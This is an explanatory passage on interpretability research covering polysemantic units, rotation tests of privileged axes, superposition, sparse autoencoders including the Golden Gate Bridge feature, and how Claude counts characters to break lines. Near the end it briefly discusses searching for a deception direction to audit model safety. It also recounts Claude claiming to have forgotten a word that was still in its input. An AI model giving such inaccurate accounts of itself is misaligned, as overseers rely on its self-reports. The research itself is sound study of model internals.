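But many units have no single meaning. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a unit in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these shared some subtle feature, they generated images that strongly activate the unit. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common feature. Units like this one, called polysemantic, make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is the natural unit of computation but not a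 natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions.

A unit that responds to both cats and cars can still track cats much better than a random mixture of all the units in its layer would. Mixed responses therefore don't show that single units are meaningless and that only directions matter. To show that the units are arbitrary, a study would have to find that random mixtures track concepts just as well.

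One claim is that the same axes recur across separately trained networks, so that the networks end up with similar units. A separate claim is that an axis matches a property people can name, such as plural number. An axis could recur in every model without matching a nameable property, or match one in only a single model.

### Turning the axes

Suppose a layer has two units, and the first tracks whether a word is plural while the second tracks whether it is pleasant. The rotation test describes the same four points using axes turned by 45 degrees. In general, turning the axes by an angle θ changes the coordinates (x, y) to

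x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | New axis 1 | New axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| wars | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| flower | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| war | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The rotation leaves every distance between words unchanged. "Flowers" and "wars", for example, are still 2 apart. A linear probe can still read plural number perfectly by subtracting new axis 2 from new axis 1 and dividing by 1.41. But while unit 1 had a correlation of 1 with plural number before the rotation, the best correlation for either new axis is 0.71. In a layer of hundreds of units, a random rotation spreads the property over all of them, so each one correlates only weakly with it.

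New axis 1 is also polysemantic, since it responds to both plurals and pleasant words. But the two properties are still at right angles, so they are not in superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways units can have several meanings without superposition.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied the test to AlexNet, an image network trained to recognise places. They counted how many distinct concepts matched at least one of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. After a random rotation the count fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotation destroyed no information, because the next layer could undo it. So, at least in this network, the match with nameable concepts depends on the particular axes that training produced.

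The rotation test can also check whether the same axes recur across networks and brains. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, compared copies of an image network trained from different random starting weights. The copies' units matched more closely than randomly rotated axes did, and the match weakened steadily as the rotation grew. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes between individual brains, between networks of different designs, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. However, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that a network can reach the same accuracy with many different sets of axes.

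### Twelve language models

In November 2026, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues extended the rotation test to language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They examined 12 models from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The largest has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They studied the residual stream, where theory gives the least reason to expect meaningful axes.

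To compare two models, they gave both the same 627 sentences and averaged each unit's activations over each sentence. Every unit then had a list of 627 values. For each unit in the target model, they looked for the unit in the source model whose values correlated with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively. They did this matching on 60% of the sentences and scored the matched pairs on a separate 20%. The score is

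s = (1/d) Σⱼ σⱼ · r(xₘ₍ⱼ₎, yⱼ)

where yⱼ is target unit j, xₘ₍ⱼ₎ is the source unit matched to it, σⱼ is +1 or −1 according to the sign of their correlation during matching, r is their correlation on the held-out sentences, and d is the number of target units. Then they rotated the source model's axes at random, repeated the matching from scratch and computed the score again. If the native axes were arbitrary, they would be one more random choice and would score no better than the rotated ones.

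Between models, the native axes scored 0.27 on average and the rotated axes 0.25. Each of the 12 pairs matched Pythia-160M with another model, and the native axes scored higher in all of them. In one pair, the other model was a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start. This pair had the highest agreement, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score about as much as it lowered the others. A shared architecture therefore raised overall agreement without increasing the native axes' advantage over the rotated ones.

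De Varda and colleagues next replaced the target model with recordings of the brain's language areas from a 2018 study, in which people read the same sentences in a scanner. Each target was now a voxel, a small measured volume of brain tissue. On the 384 sentences of one experiment, the score was 0.065 with native axes and 0.054 with rotated ones. On the 243 sentences of another, it was 0.071 with native axes and 0.052 with rotated ones. All 12 models scored higher with their native axes in both experiments. The scores are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Two scans of the same voxel had an average correlation of 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. The second experiment's result becomes marginal if only positive correlations count as matches, which De Varda and colleagues trace to an oddity in the late layers of the largest GPT-2.

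These comparisons test recurrence. The tests for nameable content used linguistic properties as targets. Some were yes-or-no labels, such as whether an invented word had the right ending or whether a sentence was grammatical. Others were people's ratings of 13,372 words, such as how strongly a word relates to sight or how pleasant it is.

| Property | Native score minus rotated score | Models with a positive gap | Score of the best rotation |
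|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The last column comes from a search for the rotation that best matches single axes to the targets, again scored on held-out data. The best rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target. For the brain, when de Varda and colleagues included all the voxels in the language areas, the randomly rotated, native and best scores were 0.037, 0.044 and 0.057 in one experiment and 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067 in the other. The native axes were about a third of the way from random to best. For the linguistic properties and the other models, the gap between native and best was larger. This is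 why the paper's title includes the phrase "partially canonical".

### How much a small gap can support

A unit accounts for about 7% of the variation in its partner at a correlation of 0.27, and about 6% at 0.25. That difference is too small to justify studying single units on its own. But the test was of whether the axes are arbitrary, and if they were, there would be no difference at all, so a small, consistent gap is enough to refute the claim. The average gap was positive for all eight targets at each of four depths in the models, and statistically significant in 28 of these 32 cases. The 12 models are not 12 independent trials, since four are versions of GPT-2 and three are versions of Mamba, but the gap also appears across families.

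Studying individual units in a language model therefore reveals something that studying random directions would miss. The result also shows a limitation of many common methods for comparing networks with each other or with brains. These methods use only the distances between activation vectors, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so they cannot detect whether individual units agree.

The study tested whether a unit tracks a property better than a random direction does. A polysemantic unit can pass that test, so the result is not evidence of grandmother cells. The gap between the original units and the best rotation also shows how much of the readable information lies off the axes. Rotating an axis until it tracks a property as well as possible is much like training a linear probe, so the last column of the table largely restates that directions outperform single units. De Varda and colleagues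 found that using a single rotation for all 16 linguistic tasks lowered the score by at most 0.015. This is less surprising given that each model has hundreds of axes to share among those tasks.

The study also measured how many units it takes to read a property. In the toy example, a probe for plural number reads one unit on the native axes, with weights (1, 0), and two on the rotated axes, with weights (0.71, −0.71). De Varda and colleagues trained linear probes for all their linguistic properties, and in every model the weights were concentrated on fewer units with native axes than with rotated ones. They suggest that this concentration keeps different computations from interfering with one another, but they didn't test the idea. They also didn't change any activations, so the study cannot show that the models themselves read these properties from those few units.

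Some interventions do support a role for single units, although in the MLPs rather than the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. About 100 MLP units were enough to control the model's behaviour on this task. Explanations built from these units were as compact as those built from the learned directions of sparse autoencoders.

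### Why any axes should be special

One explanation for brain cells that respond selectively to faces, places or food is that these things matter to people. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks also develop units selective for particular classes, although these classes don't matter to them. Their selectivity more likely arises because some operations act on each unit separately.

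An MLP, for instance, applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. In the toy example, it turns "wars" from (1, −1) into (1, 0), which still marks the word as plural. On the turned axes, "wars" is (0, −1.41), which becomes (0, 0), and the plural is lost. An MLP's native axes therefore differ from all others by construction. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests the activation function's role directly, using networks whose activation functions were altered to single out other directions. After training, the activations clustered around those directions and no longer around the units.

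The residual stream is harder to explain. Layers read from it and write to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every map to match and get the same model. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, nonetheless found a preference for the native axes, with a few units taking values far larger than the rest. Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when there are extreme values. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis was far above 3. After a random rotation it was almost exactly 3, the value they expected if every feature pointed in a random direction.

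Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the preference for the native axes. Transformers rescale the stream between steps in a way that depends slightly on the axes, but the extreme values persisted when the researchers removed that dependence. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic could also favour the native axes, so they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed just as well. The transformer evidently doesn't need special axes, and the preference looks like a side effect of training.

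That left Adam, the procedure most language models use to adjust their weights. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of numbers that shows how the error responds to each weight. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), the first weight changes three times as much as the second. Adam divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so on its first step both weights change by about the same amount. If the axes were turned so that the whole gradient lay along one of them, Adam would follow the gradient's direction exactly. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent.

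Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with two different optimizers. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value. With a form of plain gradient descent, it stayed at the bell-curve value throughout, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same performance. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the extreme values in a small model.

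An extreme value doesn't show that a unit carries a concept, however, and Adam's role in the matches that de Varda and colleagues found is less certain. They excluded the words with enormous activations, which had inflated their results, and standardised every unit, so large activations are unlikely to fully explain the matches. Most of the preference for native axes that they measured develops during training. In five sizes of Pythia, the gap between native and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end, with the largest rise after about 60 billion tokens of text.

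De Varda and colleagues' tentative explanation combines the two causes. The design of MLP units favors similar roles in different models, and Adam adjusts each weight from an MLP unit to a residual-stream unit separately. If a residual unit gets most of its input from a few MLP units, it could take on their tuning. They leave it to future work to test whether the residual units that recur across models are the ones fed by recurring MLP units.

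## The Golden Gate Bridge as a direction in a language model

De Varda and colleagues found directions that beat single units, but they needed labelled examples to find them. Nobody has a list of everything a language model represents. A model may well represent more things than it has units, but a layer with 4,000 units has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, fewer than the place names in an ordinary atlas. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks exceed this limit by using overlapping directions. Researchers then have to separate these directions without knowing in advance what any of them means. The best-known result is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

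### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer with two units must represent three features: rock, paper and scissors. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) place the features at the corners of a triangle, 120 degrees apart. Rock could have the direction (0, 1), paper (0.87, −0.5) and scissors (−0.87, −0.5).

A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. Any two of the three directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength. A ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

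| Active features | Activation vector | Readings for rock, paper, scissors | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | (0, 1) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| rock and paper | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One active feature is recovered exactly, two are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, 99% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. That share falls to 43% if each is active half the time. The sign of the overlap also matters, because a ReLU on its own removes negative false readings but would let one of +0.5 through.

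Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and reconstruct it with a ReLU. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) recount in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that the networks packed more features into the same dimensions when features were rarer, and that the ReLU was essential for suppressing the small overlaps.

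Features can overlap because a model lacks room to keep them separate, or because the concepts they represent are related. Ivanov and colleagues give an example of each: "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" can share dimensions because they seldom appear in the same text, while the days of the week share dimensions because they form a cycle. Representing the days as seven unrelated directions would lose that cycle.

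### How many features fit

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out the limits of this packing. They assume m features, of which at most k are active on any input, with strengths between −1 and 1. The active features' directions add up, as in the triangle. A weighted sum of the units must then recover every strength with an error below ε. Their proof shows that random directions achieve this with about

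d = 4k² ln(m) / ε²

units. The square comes from the overlaps. Up to k active features can disturb a reading, so each overlap has to stay below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which means that d must grow with k²/ε². The logarithm allows for the unluckiest pair among the m features.

For a million features, 10 of them active at once, and an error below 0.5, the formula gives about 22,000 units. Doubling the number of active features quadruples the number of units to 88,000. With 10 active features, raising the total to a trillion only doubles the original 22,000 units to 44,000. The number of features a layer can store therefore grows exponentially with its number of units, if few are active at once.

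Choosing the directions more cleverly can't reduce the number of units much. Garg and colleagues proved that this number must grow at least as fast as k² log(m/k) / log k. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't change this growth when features are simply present or absent. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if a threshold can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it after the ReLU, a threshold could also separate them before it. A slower, nonlinear decoder can search for the smallest set of strengths that explains the whole vector. The number of units it needs grows with k instead of k², so a layer can hold more features than the next layer can read in one step.

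These guarantees cover the worst case, in which all the overlaps shift a reading in the same direction. With 300 active features, the formula requires about 20 million units to store a million features, far more than using one unit per feature. Usually, overlaps with opposite signs partly cancel. For random directions, the typical error with k active features and d units is about √(k/d), or 0.17 with 300 active features and 10,000 units. If occasional errors are acceptable, a network can therefore store many more features in the same number of units. The theorems describe what a layer could store, but they don't establish whether trained language models store features this way.

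### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to undo the packing. It is a separate network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer under study. Researchers collect activation vectors from a language model and train the SAE to rebuild them, without changing the language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the study that found the Golden Gate Bridge direction, used the following version.

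The encoder turns the activation vector x into a strength for each entry i in a dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights and bᵢ a learned offset. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the entries that are active:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of entry i and c is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

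The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty, an SAE could lower the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long, without making the strengths any sparser. Other SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

The sparsity penalty also lets an SAE find features without labels. An SAE could rebuild paper's vector, (0.87, −0.5), from two entries along the units' axes, with a penalty of 0.87 + 0.5 = 1.37. If it used one entry pointing at paper, the penalty would be 1. If rock, paper and scissors usually occur one at a time, the dictionary with the lowest penalty has one entry for each.

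People or another language model then label each entry by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and proposing a description. To check four of these descriptions, Templeton and colleagues sampled about 1,000 activations of each entry and had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade the passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

### The bridge in Claude

Anthropic's researchers first reported interpretable SAE entries in October 2023, in a one-layer transformer. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token (a word or part of one), and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

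One entry in the largest dictionary, number 31,164,353, responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In every case, this entry had the highest average activation in the dictionary. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

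The researchers then clamped the entry, holding its strength at a chosen value while the model ran. When they held it at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a version with the entry amplified online for 24 hours in May 2024. According to the company's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, this version recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll and, when asked for a love story, wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

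The entry did not simply duplicate a single unit. In a random sample of entries from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in an earlier MLP. Claude 3 Opus described 100 random entries and 100 random units and then predicted their activity on new text, and it did significantly better on the entries.

The bridge demonstration shows that later layers respond to the direction, but it amplified the direction to ten times its natural maximum, which is far outside normal operation. It also mainly changed the topic of the model's output, which is the easiest effect to produce. Two other entries provide better evidence that the model computes with these directions. One responded to a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme code, and to errors such as dividing by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Amplifying it made the model produce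 an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. The other entry responded to functions that add numbers. Amplifying it while the model evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 changed the answer from 2 to 3.

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits strong activations better than weak ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time this entry is active. Templeton and colleagues also found that specificity fell as activations weakened, and they suggest several possible causes, including related landmarks and overlap between directions. They argue that strong activations matter more because these affect the model's behaviour most. They had more difficulty measuring how often an entry is inactive when its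 concept is present, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check.

### Tests against simpler methods

If SAE entries match the concepts a model uses, probes trained on them should work well, particularly when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained probes on selected SAE entries from the language model Gemma-2-9B and compared them with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activation vectors.

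For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and then tested each choice on new examples. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score on the new examples. Including them brought no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one answer rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, SAE probes did no better when some training labels were wrong and often did worse when the test examples differed in kind from the training ones.

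Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE entries on one dataset when they used each entry's highest value anywhere in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach, and the share of datasets on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text.

Their entry for "living room" contrasts sharply with the bridge entry. It recognised the English phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, but it scored only 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. This narrowness was not apparent from its clear label or its English score. The entry came from a different model and a smaller dictionary than the bridge entry, so the two results don't conflict, but each new entry needs its own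 test in other languages.

These results remove a reason for thinking that the entries in an SAE's dictionary are the natural parts of the model's activity. They don't show that SAE directions are unreal, because a logistic regression can combine all the units at once and doesn't need a dictionary to find one labelled property.

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. A dictionary therefore depends partly on its training run, and a missing entry may be one that this run didn't learn. Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported the same year that SAEs can also find interpretable features in transformers with random, untrained weights. Random weights still give different words different vectors, so an entry for one word can reflect the input instead of anything the network learned. As with probes, a convincing label is therefore weak evidence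 of a learned concept until researchers have compared the result with one from a random network. Changes in the model's behaviour, such as the false sum, are harder to explain this way.

### What a dictionary can miss

An SAE can fail to recover features even when the activations are exactly a superposition of them. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE that encodes and decodes with the same directions and has no sparsity penalty. They prove that its best solution generally recovers the original features only when they are so sparse that almost every input has at most one.

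Their example uses the triangle again, with strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) for rock, paper and scissors. The readings after the ReLU are (0.3, 0, 0), so two of the three features vanish. Part of this loss occurs in the layer itself. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength gives (0.4, 0.2, 0) and leaves the activation vector unchanged, which means no decoder could tell the two cases apart. But the SAE also fails to recover the sparser explanation, (0.4, 0.2, 0), because its encoder computes each feature's reading in a single step and ignores the other features. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the reconstruction error to the dimensions that mix the most features, and report that this makes the entries easier to interpret.

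A larger dictionary can split one entry into several. The single "San Francisco" entry in the smallest dictionary for Claude became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains why this added detail may not improve our understanding of the model. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large SAE may learn nine entries, one for each combination, instead of the six directions the model uses.

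The sparsity penalty even encourages this. If the directions for "red" and "circle" are at right angles and have length 1, the penalty for describing a red circle with both is 2. With a single entry of length 1 in the direction of their sum, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. The penalty that isolated paper in the triangle can therefore also merge an attribute with its neighbour. It can also break a smooth curve, such as one representing a count of characters, into separate entries.

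Even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. About 65% of its 34 million entries never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use. Rare concepts were less likely to have an entry. Templeton and colleagues estimate that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion active entries. They expect that finding every feature with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

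### The case for using them anyway

Templeton and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful because, once trained, they provide millions of candidate directions, and a few prompts are often enough to find a relevant one, even one that nobody had thought to look for. This argument doesn't require SAE directions to outperform a probe's. In one example, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, though a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its input. A direction for internal conflict was active just before the reply. Amplifying it made Claude repeat the word and reply that it couldn't forget it.

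They also built simple steering directions from the same few examples they had used to find particular SAE entries, by subtracting the activations for one kind of prompt from those for another. In most cases these directions failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where the SAE entry succeeded. They tried only a few cases and left open whether the SAE entries' advantage would matter in practice.

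Directions obtained independently of SAEs provide further support. Saurez and colleagues took a direction for France, for example, from the model's activity on the word "France". They found that SAEs trained without class labels had learned dictionary entries aligned with such directions. This agreement makes it less likely that the entries are an accident of one dictionary, although both methods assume that concepts are directions.

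Kantamneni and colleagues do not reject SAEs altogether. They note that probing is only a stand-in for usefulness, and that even a perfect list of a model's features might improve probes only slightly. An SAE can also separate several patterns in a dataset, while an ordinary probe returns a single direction. For example, one SAE entry seemed to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, but it responded mostly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. Another entry, for ungrammatical sentences, led them to suspect errors in a standard grammar dataset, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the sampled labels. Ordinary probes could also expose both problems, so the SAE's advantage was convenience.

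SAEs can also serve as measuring instruments. Bereska and colleagues use them to estimate how much superposition a layer has. They calculate each entry's share pᵢ of the total activity and then

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four entries share the activity equally, F is 4, which in a layer with two units gives two effective features per unit. In toy models, where the true value is known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. Researchers used the measure to test whether superposition makes networks easy to fool with slightly altered inputs. Contrary to that prediction, training networks to resist such inputs sometimes increased superposition. The quality of the dictionary limits the measure's accuracy, but nobody has to name the entries. Researchers have also trained SAEs on a weather model. Other methods skip the dictionary and turn a model's activity directly into text.

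### Some directions or all of them

The examples of the bridge, the code errors and the additions support the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts are represented as directions, but not the strong form, that all concepts are. The essay by the DeepMind researcher, who works on SAEs, accepts the weak form. It argues that successful examples can't establish the strong form, because an SAE is designed to find only directions and will therefore turn up cases that fit the hypothesis.

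The essay separates the strong form from the further assumption that each direction has one meaning people can understand. For example, a model might count how many times it has repeated some internal step. A direction could represent that count without matching anything in the text, so the passages that activate it most would look meaningless. The direction's meaning would become clear only from the computation that uses it.

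The two forms lead to different conclusions about London's missing boroughs. Templeton and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found, which follows if every concept the model represents has its own direction. They acknowledged that the model might instead represent a rare concept by combining several common features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

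The essay also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess player may follow the rule for moving knights through a collection of habits, without storing the rule itself anywhere. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because that move did better in a search through many possible continuations. The program must represent its choice somewhere, but it may have no single internal state that represents the reason.

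A search for one worrying direction, such as a direction for deception, can succeed even if only the weak form is true. Some researchers have proposed declaring a model safe after listing all its features and checking each one. That plan can work only if the strong form is true, because a tendency the model represents only tacitly would not appear on the list.

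## Counting characters in a line: a quantity stored along a curve

A single direction suits a concept that can be more or less present, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but is less suitable for a long scale of exact values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found a different arrangement for one such scale, the number of characters since the last line break, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another of Anthropic's language models.

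The model needs this number to continue text with fixed-width lines, such as old emails and court rulings. In one of the study's prompts, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add 9 characters, including the space before it, and bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

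The model receives text as a list of token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token has. To predict a line break, it has to estimate the length of the current line, the maximum width (from earlier lines) and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

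### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe on the residual stream after the first two layers explained 98.5% of the variation in the character count. To see how the counts are arranged, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis to the 150 averages. Six directions captured 95% of the variance, and in this six-dimensional space the counts traced a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. A helix advances along its axis as it winds, which would explain why a linear probe can read the count so well even though the counts lie on a curve.

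Such a curve is a representation manifold, the term for any curve or surface that activation vectors trace as a graded concept changes value. The circle of months is another example.

A curve in six dimensions can store 150 character counts as vectors that have similar lengths but are still far enough apart to distinguish. A straight line would have to be 149 units long to keep neighbouring counts 1 unit apart. Transformers also rescale the residual stream between steps, which evens out the lengths of the vectors and would crowd the counts on a line together. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this but take 150 dimensions.

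The curve bends repeatedly because six dimensions are too few to arrange so many counts ideally, with the vector for 42 similar to those for 41 and 43 and at right angles to those for distant counts. Instead, as two counts get further apart, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. Keeping only the strongest waves in the pattern of similarity leaves ripples, as it does with the months. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve, even though the simulation involved no language or training.

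The researchers had first noticed the count in a sparse dictionary, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. Ten of its entries each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider for larger counts. Place cells in the brains of mice respond similarly. Each fires when the mouse is in a certain part of its surroundings, and together they indicate its position. Brains also represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. The model's count is approximate too, since probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about 5 characters. These similar responses don't show that brains and transformers compute position in the same way.

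### From token lengths to a line break

The model computes the count mainly in the attention steps of the first two layers. Each attention step has several heads, which work in parallel and gather information from different earlier tokens. At the start of a line, the heads that matter for counting attend to the last line break. After a certain number of tokens, they shift to the tokens since the break.

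One head in the first layer, for example, attends to the line break for about four tokens and adds a vector for a count of 5 to 20. After that, the line should have about eight tokens of about five characters each, so the head adds a vector for a count of 40. It then lowers this estimate if the recent tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads shift their attention earlier or later. Each head in the first layer writes almost along a straight line, and the curve comes from adding their outputs. Five of these heads together explained 93% of the variation in the count, and 11 heads from the first two layers explained 97%.

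Next, the model compares the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve at the tokens for earlier line breaks. A head decides how much to attend to an earlier token by applying one linear map to the current token's vector and another to the earlier token's vector, and then taking their dot product. To see how this can measure the space left on a line, suppose that both curves are circles with 2 degrees per character. A count of i is then at an angle of 2i degrees and a width of k at 2k degrees. If the head's maps rotate the count forward by c characters, the dot product is

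cos(2° · (k − i − c))

The score is highest when exactly c characters remain. With c = 8 and a width of 50, the score is 1 at a count of 42 and 0.44 at a count of 10. The same head works for every width because the score depends only on the difference between k and i. If the model stored both numbers along a single direction, the dot product would be a multiple of i × k and would keep growing as the line got longer, without a peak near the edge.

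Gurnee and colleagues found heads that perform this rotation and called them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the probe directions for counts and widths was at most about 0.25, and it was highest when the count equalled the width. Applying a boundary head's maps raised the maximum similarity to almost 1 and moved it to counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

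A single boundary head produces similar output with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so the model uses about three at a time, each with a different offset. Their combined output traces a curve in two dimensions on which all the relevant values are distinct.

In the last step, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so they can be treated as two coordinates. "Aluminum" is at (8, 9), because 8 characters remain and the word needs 9. "Tin" is at (8, 4). A straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't, so a single weighted sum, the first coordinate minus the second, is enough to tell them apart. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it would rank a random position that needs a line break above one that doesn't 91% of the time. Some errors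 occur because the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain. The study doesn't explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words that consist of several tokens.

### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count's main directions from an early layer. This greatly increased the model's prediction error where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. They then edited the count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for a different one. Editing only the six dimensions the curve occupies was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar edits to the number of characters remaining also worked.

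A further test required no editing of the model's internal states. Some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in git diffs (listings of changes to code). When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, it drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. They compared 180 two-character strings and found that the model usually still favoured a line break. The strings that disrupted the prediction most were mostly code symbols and separators, and the disruption was correlated with how much attention a string drew away from the line break. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers used it to predict an otherwise surprising error.

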